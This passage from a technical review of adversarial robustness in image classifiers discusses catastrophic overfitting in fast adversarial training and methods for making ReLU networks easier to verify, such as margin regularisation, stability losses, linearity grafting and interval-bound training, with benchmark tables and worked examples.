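Measuring the slopes adds almost no computation. Training already computes one gradient for the attack and another for the weight update, and the second needs to go back only one more layer to reach the input. *SORA* reports that the method prevented collapse on several datasets and architectures with one set of hyperparameters. The method responds to non-linearity but does not penalise it, so its success is evidence that training can stay stable without enforced linearity.

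### The remedies under one protocol

Papers on fast adversarial training often use different networks, schedules and attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them under the same conditions. The CIFAR-10 results below are the mean ± standard deviation over three 100-epoch runs of a ResNet-18.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
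|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random starts | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 2,943 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 2,605 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 7,027 |

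FGSM appears to avoid collapse because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. The table therefore shows each method's peak robustness and omits any later collapse.

GradAlign and N-FGSM differ in robustness by no more than the variation between runs, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign was less robust than N-FGSM and took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 seconds for multi-step PGD training. LIET removes label information to prevent collapse and has no explicit linearity penalty. It comes within half a point of multi-step training and takes 37% as long.

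ELLE's results varied widely across its three runs. If two of the runs had similar results, the mean and standard deviation imply about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack for those two and 3% for the third. By the same calculation, the third run kept about 37% under 50-step PGD and 47% under ten-step PGD, so the checkpoint selection would not have rejected it. This looks like gradient masking, which a penalty on the loss at random points can miss. ELLE was much more stable on Tiny-ImageNet. It matched N-FGSM there at 18.8% under AutoAttack but took more than twice as long.

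### When training starts from a robust network

Collapse is much less of a problem when training starts from a network that is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a Swin Transformer that others had trained adversarially on new datasets. Plain FGSM didn't collapse at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. On average, it was 0.39 points less robust than PGD fine-tuning at 4/255 and 1.39 points less robust at 8/255, and it took about a quarter of the time.

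Zhao and Bagchi compared FGSM training with and without GradAlign, a linearity penalty, at ε = 8/255 on Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs. Across four ways of fine-tuning, average robust accuracy was 53.68% both with and without the penalty, but training with GradAlign took 51% longer.

When they fine-tuned all the weights, this stability weakened at larger perturbations. Signs of overfitting appeared at ε = 12/255, and at 16/255 FGSM was 10 points less robust than PGD. When they trained only the final classification layer, FGSM remained stable even at 32/255. They suggest that fixing most of the weights prevents the network from learning the features that lead to collapse. This result fits the linearity explanation, since adversarial training makes the loss more linear and a mostly fixed network has little freedom to make it nonlinear again. But it would also fit any other explanation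 in which collapse requires large changes to the network's features.

Some networks trained from scratch also need no penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. In ImageNet experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, networks at 2/255 were slightly more robust without ELLE-A (42.6%) than with it (41.5%). At 8/255, where FGSM did collapse, ELLE-A raised robust accuracy from 5.2% to 12.4%.

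### Does lost linearity cause the collapse?

A collapsed network resists FGSM but not PGD, which is impossible if its loss is linear across the perturbation ball. Collapse therefore involves a loss of linearity by definition, so seeing the two together is little evidence that one causes the other. Better evidence comes from their timing and from experiments that change one and observe the effect on the other.

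The timing suggests that losing local linearity causes the collapse. In the run that *SORA* examined batch by batch, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, but accuracies under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825. Pan found a longer decline, with the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Experiments with GradAlign also support this explanation, because the method penalises only misaligned gradients and prevents the collapse. Still, an early decline could be the first symptom of some other change, and a penalty can prevent a collapse that has another cause.

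*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) provides evidence against a simple causal link between loss of linearity and collapse. In a small convolutional network, high local linearity was enough to prevent collapse but not necessary, and robustness did not fall at the same time as linearity. A network can therefore lose much of its linearity and remain robust, presumably as long as FGSM can still use its gradients to find damaging perturbations.

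Changing the data can also cause the collapse. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues added a simple class-identifying pattern to each image. Networks trained on these images collapsed at smaller ε than networks trained on the originals. The experiment suggests that the loss becomes curved because this lets the network keep using easy but fragile features that FGSM training would otherwise penalise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a related change, that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. That observation alone doesn't establish whether those features disappear before the collapse.

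*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training images so that the network learns to give a particular answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to read the label from this pattern through a separate pathway. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify attacked images better than clean ones.

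To test the idea, they added a training term that pushes each image's attack direction away from the average for its class. With random-start FGSM at ε = 16/255, the unmodified network ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and zero under 50-step PGD. With the added term, the accuracies were 44.2% and 21.0%. The result supports the backdoor explanation, but the term also makes attack directions more varied, which might help for the reason *SORA* gives. Zhao and colleagues also prevented collapse by penalising weights far from their layer's average, which recalls the oversized Laplace filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network.

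Pan attributes the collapse to how the weights move during training. He compared a running average of the weights with the current weights at twelve points around the collapse, and measured the loss and robustness along the straight line between each pair. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along any line. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along the line from the average to the current weights. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

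This seems to conflict with the idea that bending the loss lowers the training loss. The measured flatness may be partly due to the benchmark's label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to wrong classes. With the usual form of smoothing at the benchmark's setting, the loss can't fall below about 1.4, while guessing gives 2.3. If the loss is near 2, a 7.5% change is 0.15, about a sixth of the range between 1.4 and 2.3. Averaged weights also tend to have a lower loss than current ones, which could hide a fall in the loss between successive checkpoints.

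Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops too far. He combined it with a training method that, without the resets, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With them, no run ended in collapse, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as multi-step training in Pan and Yao's benchmark. But the resets fail with plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. Since Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, the resets' success with the other method supports his explanation only indirectly.

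The accounts based on features, triggers and weight drift mainly address why a network's loss starts to become non-linear. They are compatible with the linearity account, which explains why FGSM then stops finding adversarial examples. The evidence best supports the view that losing linearity is a necessary step in the collapse and that other causes act earlier. A penalty on non-linearity such as GradAlign can block that step, but N-FGSM usually prevents the collapse at ordinary ε in about a third of GradAlign's training time.

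## How do larger linear regions make robustness easier to verify?

Penalties on the loss surface make a network harder to attack, but they don't guarantee that it will resist attacks nobody has tried. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on MNIST with single-step attacks and the GradAlign penalty. At ε = 0.1, it kept 97.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD with 100 restarts. Yet a leading verifier, given five minutes per image, could certify only one of 1,000 test images. The network may well be robust on most of the others, but the verifier ran out of time before it could prove this.

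The main obstacle was that 31% of the hidden units were unstable, meaning they might be on for some inputs in the perturbation ball and off for others.

### Why exact verification is hard

To certify an image, a verifier has to show that the correct class's score stays above every other score throughout the ball. This is easy if no unit changes state there, because the network is then a single affine function and one formula gives the worst case. Each unit that does change state can be on or off, so k of these unstable units allow up to 2ᵏ linear regions in the ball, as in Zhu and colleagues' upper bound. With 100 unstable units, the bound is about 10³⁰ regions.

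The total number of units affects the difficulty of verification much less than the number of unstable ones. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 units, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 units that are all unstable. Many of the 2ᵏ activation patterns of k unstable units usually don't occur in the ball, but the verifier still has to rule them out. Verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

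Exact verifiers mostly use one of two designs. Mixed-integer programming represents the state of each unstable unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute a cheap lower bound on the margin between the correct class and its rivals over the whole ball.
2. If the bound is positive, the ball is certified.
3. If not, choose an unstable unit and split the ball into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off.
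4. Bound each part separately, and keep splitting the parts that fail.

Given enough time, both designs either certify the image or find an adversarial example. In practice, researchers set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if the verifier exceeds it.

### The distance to each kind of boundary

Inside one linear region, two distances are enough. One is the distance from x to the nearest region boundary, the same measure of region size as before:

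d_B(x) = min over hidden units i of |vᵢ·x + aᵢ| / ‖vᵢ‖

where vᵢ·x + aᵢ is the unit's pre-activation. The other is the distance to the decision boundary if the network's affine function at x also held everywhere else:

d_D(x) = min over classes s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖V_c − V_s‖

where c is the predicted class and V_s is the gradient of the score for class s. As before, ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball and the sum of the absolute entries for an ℓ∞ ball.

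Croce and colleagues prove that comparing the two distances gives a certificate. If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest point on the estimated decision boundary lies inside the region, where the estimate is exact, so d_D is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. If d_B is smaller, the estimate may fail beyond the region, and only d_B is guaranteed. The two-unit network f = 2h₁ − h₂ has an example of each, here in ℓ2:

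| Input | Pre-activations | f | d_B | d_D | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2/√2 = 1.41 | 2/√10 = 0.63 | The smallest perturbation is exactly 0.63 |
| (3, −1.5) | 0.5 and 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5/√2 = 0.35 | 4.5/√10 = 1.42 | No perturbation below 0.35 changes the class |

Splitting on whether h₁ is on or off shows that the guarantee at (3, −1.5) is four times too small. Where h₁ is off, f = −h₂, which is never positive, so the output stays B. Where h₁ is on, h₂ is also on up to a distance of 3.89, and the decision boundary is 1.42 away. The smallest perturbation that changes the output is therefore 1.42, but proving this requires checking a second region.

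Croce and colleagues found that d_D was the smaller distance for at most 1.1% of test images in normally trained networks, even fully connected ones. This is consistent with earlier work, in which others had found region boundaries very close to real data.

### Bounding a ball that crosses regions

When a ball crosses region boundaries, verifiers start with bounds that are fast to compute but may be loose. The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit from layer to layer. Around (3, −1.5) with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 1, the pre-activation of h₁ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of h₂ from 3.5 to 7.5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound on f of 2 × 2.5 − 3.5 = 1.5. Because this bound is positive, it can't certify the output B. The bound is loose because h₁ is largest at (4, −0.5), while h₂ is smallest at a different input, (2, −0.5).

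A linear relaxation keeps track of the input. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, describe the version used in CROWN, a widely used family of verifiers. If a unit's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h lies between two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₁ the slope is 2.5/4 = 0.625. Substituting the upper line into f gives

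f ≤ 1.25(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 0.25x₁ + 2.25x₂ − 0.375

This is largest at (4, −0.5), where it equals −0.5, so the output is certainly B throughout the ball.

The vertical gap between the two lines is −u·l/(u − l), or 0.94 for h₁. A stable unit needs no relaxation, so it has no gap. With fewer unstable units, the bounds are therefore tighter before any splitting, and the verifier has fewer units to split.

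### Pushing both boundaries away

Croce and colleagues turned the two distances into a training penalty called maximum margin regularisation (MMR):

max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D)

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D is negative if the network misclassifies x. With both targets set to 1, the penalty is 0.37 at (2, 1), entirely because the decision boundary is too close, and 0.65 at (3, −1.5), entirely because the region boundary is too close. In practice, MMR averages over several of the nearest boundaries, since moving one at a time would be slow, and gradually reduces how many it includes during training.

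The table shows CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255 for a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier can prove robust.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
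| MMR | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Convex relaxation (Wong and Kolter) | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

Wong and Kolter's method trains on the loss computed from a linear relaxation of the whole ball. It has the highest certified accuracy, but MMR with adversarial training is 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, 96.4% of images could be certified after MMR with adversarial training. With adversarial training alone, the same architecture kept 97% accuracy under attack, but none of those images could be certified.

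MMR also greatly reduced verification time. A mixed-integer verifier with a limit of two minutes per image took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images for a normally trained network, so nearly every image must have reached the limit. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and resolved at least 99.3% of the images.

On German Traffic Signs, a dataset of road sign photographs, MMR enlarged the regions so much that the two distances gave the exact smallest perturbation for over 94% of test images on fully connected networks. Croce and colleagues used these values to check the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong optimiser-based method. For 18.5% of the images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary. Finding the exact answers also took about a tenth of the time. On convolutional networks, however, the two distances gave exact answers for almost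 no images, so certificates depended on general verifiers.

### Penalising units that might switch

Xiao and colleagues penalised instability directly. Their ReLU stability loss adds up, over all hidden units,

−tanh(1 + u·l)

where l and u are the unit's lower and upper limits over the ball. The product u·l is negative only for an unstable unit. Around (3, −1.5) with ε = 0.5, the limits for h₁ are −0.5 and 1.5, which gives a loss of −0.24. The limits for h₂ are 4.5 and 6.5, which gives −1, the lowest possible value. Since tanh flattens out at both ends, the loss pushes hardest on units with u·l near −1 and hardly at all on those with u·l below −10. It therefore mainly stabilises units that are already close to being stable.

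Computing the limits by interval arithmetic adds little computation to training, but its errors accumulate with depth. Xiao and colleagues reduced them by cancelling terms that pass through units known to be on. At (2, 1) with ε = 0.4, for example, plain interval arithmetic puts f between −0.4 and 4.4. Both units are on throughout this ball, so f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 and its exact range is 0.4 to 3.6. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable units by 129%, and the improved version by less than 37%.

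For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the verifier certified 19% of the images when given an hour for each. Adding an L1 penalty and deleting weights below 0.001 raised this to 89% with a limit of two minutes per image, because sparse weights give the solver fewer variables. Also replacing units that were almost always on or almost always off raised it to 92%.

Adding the stability loss to these changes made verification 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 13 times as fast on MNIST, where clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With a larger weight on the loss, an MNIST network had 16% as many unstable units and could be verified 65 times as fast, but its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

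| Data and ε | Stability loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.9% | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| | yes | 98.7% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 64.6% | 51.6% | 45.5% |
| | yes | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| | yes | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy almost tripled while accuracy under PGD fell by 4.5 points, so the network had become easier to verify but slightly easier to attack. By contrast, when Xiao and colleagues used a larger network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, its accuracy under PGD was higher than the small network's (93.3% against 92.1%), but its certified accuracy was far lower (59.6% against 80.7%) because the verifier timed out more often.

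### Enlarging regions to stabilise gradients

Lee and colleagues wanted larger regions for a different purpose, which was to make input gradients more stable. Many methods use these gradients to explain a network's predictions, but an explanation is of little use if the gradient changes completely a short distance away. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to increase only d_B, with no term for the decision boundary.

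Maximising the minimum of a ratio is difficult, because the loss surface is rough and each update moves only one boundary. They replaced it with a sum over all hidden units:

λ·Σ (‖vᵢ‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|))

Here zᵢ is the unit's pre-activation, vᵢ is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ and C are weights. Smaller gradients and larger pre-activations both move the unit's boundary away from x. A linear SVM widens the margin around its decision boundary in much the same way.

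Computing the gradient vᵢ for every unit normally takes one backward pass per unit. Lee and colleagues avoided this by freezing the activation pattern at x, which makes the network linear. Passing each input coordinate through this linear network, along with an all-zero input, gives the gradients of all units at once. When they used three randomly chosen coordinates per update instead of all 784, an MNIST training step took a little over twice as long as an ordinary one.

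On a fully connected MNIST network, the median ℓ2 distance to the nearest region boundary rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.030 with a loss of one percentage point. In the latter case, some regions grew large enough to contain several test images, including similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1 and 7.

Even after a fifty-fold increase, the linear regions are small compared with the perturbations used in typical attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 on MNIST allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8, almost a hundred times the larger median. The method is useful for explanations, but its regions are therefore far too small to certify a typical ball on their own.

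Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on Caltech256 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. Calculating d_B required too much computation at that size, so they sampled gradients from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/256. The penalty reduced the median change in the gradient by only 6%. They also searched the ball for the input at which the gradient differed most. Across 1,024 test images, this input received a different label 40 times with the penalty and 42 times without it. This is no evidence that more stable gradients made the predictions more robust, although the search was not designed to change the label.

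### Replacing unstable units with linear ones

Chen and colleagues removed unstable units after training, in a procedure they call linearity grafting:

1. Train a network with single-step attacks and GradAlign.
2. Rank its units by how many images each is unstable for, and by how much each matters to the output, judged by the size of the gradient at the unit.
3. Choose units that are often unstable but matter little.
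4. Replace the ReLU in each chosen unit with a straight line, a·z + b, where z is its pre-activation.
5. Train a and b along with the network's weights for another 100 epochs.

A grafted unit is linear and has no on and off states, so the verifier never has to split it. The table gives results with half of all units grafted, at ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The largest network has 17.2 million parameters.

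| Network | Grafted | Unstable units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers, MNIST | no | 31.3% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 0.1% |
| | yes | 5.9% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 82.3% |
| 4 layers, CIFAR-10 | no | 15.9% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 37.4% |
| | yes | 5.4% | 74.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | no | 17.8% | 84.9% | 68.1% | 1.3% |
| | yes | 4.3% | 62.2% | 47.7% | 39.1% |
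| Wide 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | no | out of memory | 90.7% | 73.6% | none |
| | yes | 4.4% | 62.6% | 49.4% | 28.3% |

Before grafting, the larger CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate on clean and attacked images. Grafting reduced their clean accuracy by more than 20 points, and the smallest network then had the highest clean, attacked and certified accuracy. Verifying the smallest network took an average of 39 seconds per image, compared with 156 for the largest.

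Clean and certified accuracy both depend heavily on which units are grafted. With half the units chosen at random, certified accuracy on MNIST was only 12%. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, choosing the least important units regardless of stability kept clean accuracy at 82.4%, but certified accuracy was just 2.1%. Choosing the most unstable units raised certified accuracy to 38.7% but lowered clean accuracy to 59.4%.

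When Chen and colleagues deleted the chosen units of the four-layer network by setting them to zero, certified accuracy was still 48.4% and clean accuracy 73.2%. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing unstable units, and the trainable straight line adds one or two points.

### The price of fewer bends

A ReLU network is nonlinear only where a unit switches between active and inactive. If every unit is stable around every training image, the network is affine in the ball around each image and can be nonlinear only between these balls. If every unit is grafted, meaning its ReLU is replaced with a linear function, the whole network is a linear classifier. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting 80% of the units instead of 50% left fewer than 2% of them unstable, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.1% to 61.2% and certified accuracy from 50.4% to 44.4%. The loss in clean accuracy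 outweighed the benefit of easier verification.

Networks can still perform well on simple tasks despite this loss of expressive power. Xiao and colleagues suspect that most networks have more units than they need, which would explain why stabilizing units reduces accuracy so little on MNIST. They also suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units.

Larger regions alone don't make a network robust, because d_B doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary. If we subtract 1.9 from the output of the two-unit network, every region keeps its shape and d_B at (2, 1) is still 1.41. But f at that point falls from 2 to 0.1, and a perturbation of length 0.03 now reaches the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model had a single region covering the whole input space, so one formula is enough to check its robustness, yet the model misclassified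 99% of the altered 3s and 7s.

Croce and colleagues tested this by training some networks with only the decision boundary term of MMR and others with both terms. The table gives average ℓ2 perturbation sizes. No attack can succeed below the proven bound, and the last column gives the size at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded.

| Data and network | Penalty | Proven bound | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
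| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | decision boundary only | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| | both boundaries | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| FashionMNIST, 1 hidden layer | decision boundary only | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| | both boundaries | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | decision boundary only | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| | both boundaries | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Pushing the region boundaries away raised the proven bound in every case. Its effect on the attack was inconsistent, with no change on MNIST, a large fall on FashionMNIST and a rise on traffic signs. Larger regions reliably make robustness easier to prove, but whether the network is actually more robust depends on the decision boundary.

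### Training on interval bounds

Most current methods for certified robustness don't measure linear regions. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses interval arithmetic to bound the margins over the ball. Gowal and colleagues applied it to training in 2018, computing the loss at those bounds and training the network on it. At (2, 1) with ε = 0.4, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.4 for f, so the training loss is log(1 + e^0.4) = 0.91. The true worst loss in the ball is 0.51, because f never falls below 0.4 there.

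Training can lower this loss by increasing the margin or by tightening the bounds. A unit that stays off throughout the ball has an interval of zero width, so the loss should favour switching units off. Chen and colleagues note that many certified training methods produce networks with many inactive units, which often lowers clean accuracy. IBP training therefore reduces the number of unstable units indirectly, but leaves part of the network unused.

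The loosest relaxations have outperformed tighter ones in training because the resulting loss is smoother and more continuous, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026).

On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, grafting outperformed an earlier certified training method from Xu and colleagues (2020). Grafting reached 50.4% certified accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the earlier method. Its clean accuracy was 16 points higher, and training took 1.1 hours instead of 16.3. However, certified training has since changed to make better use of branch and bound.

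The newer methods combine IBP with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises

α·(loss at the interval bounds) + (1 − α)·(loss at the attacked image)

At (2, 1) with α = 0.5, this is halfway between 0.91 and 0.51, or 0.71. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP. SABR, another such method, applies interval arithmetic to a small box around an attacked image and ignores the rest of the ball. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, so a branch-and-bound verifier has to prove robustness after training. The network can keep some unstable units if there are few enough for the verifier to split.

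### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

De Palma describes these combined losses as the state of the art for certified ReLU networks under an ℓ∞ limit. But the best certified networks still have a worse trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones. To improve this trade-off, he uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The certified network has the same architecture, and an extra loss term pulls the values that enter its last layer towards the teacher's. This improved several certified training methods, and the resulting networks had much higher certified accuracy than their teachers.

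Some of the progress reported in recent years may come from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out that every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, yet most papers report a single setting for each method. They used automated search to find the best achievable combinations of the two accuracies. Many published settings were poorly tuned, and recent advances were far smaller than claimed, especially for larger ε. No method was best everywhere, but SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

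Networks trained for verifiable robustness have stayed small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the field's standard architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network, and tests it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For TinyImageNet's 64 × 64 pixel images, the last convolutional layer already needs a larger stride to keep the computation manageable. Adversarial training, by contrast, has long worked on full-size ImageNet photographs and networks with 152 layers.

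Better verifiers have not closed this gap. De Palma notes that they still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, even with specialised relaxations and branch and bound on graphics processors. Two other kinds of certificate do not depend on the number of unstable units. One limits how steep the network can be anywhere. The other, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Both work best for ℓ2 perturbations, so the number of unstable units is still a major limit on which networks can be certified against ℓ∞ attacks.
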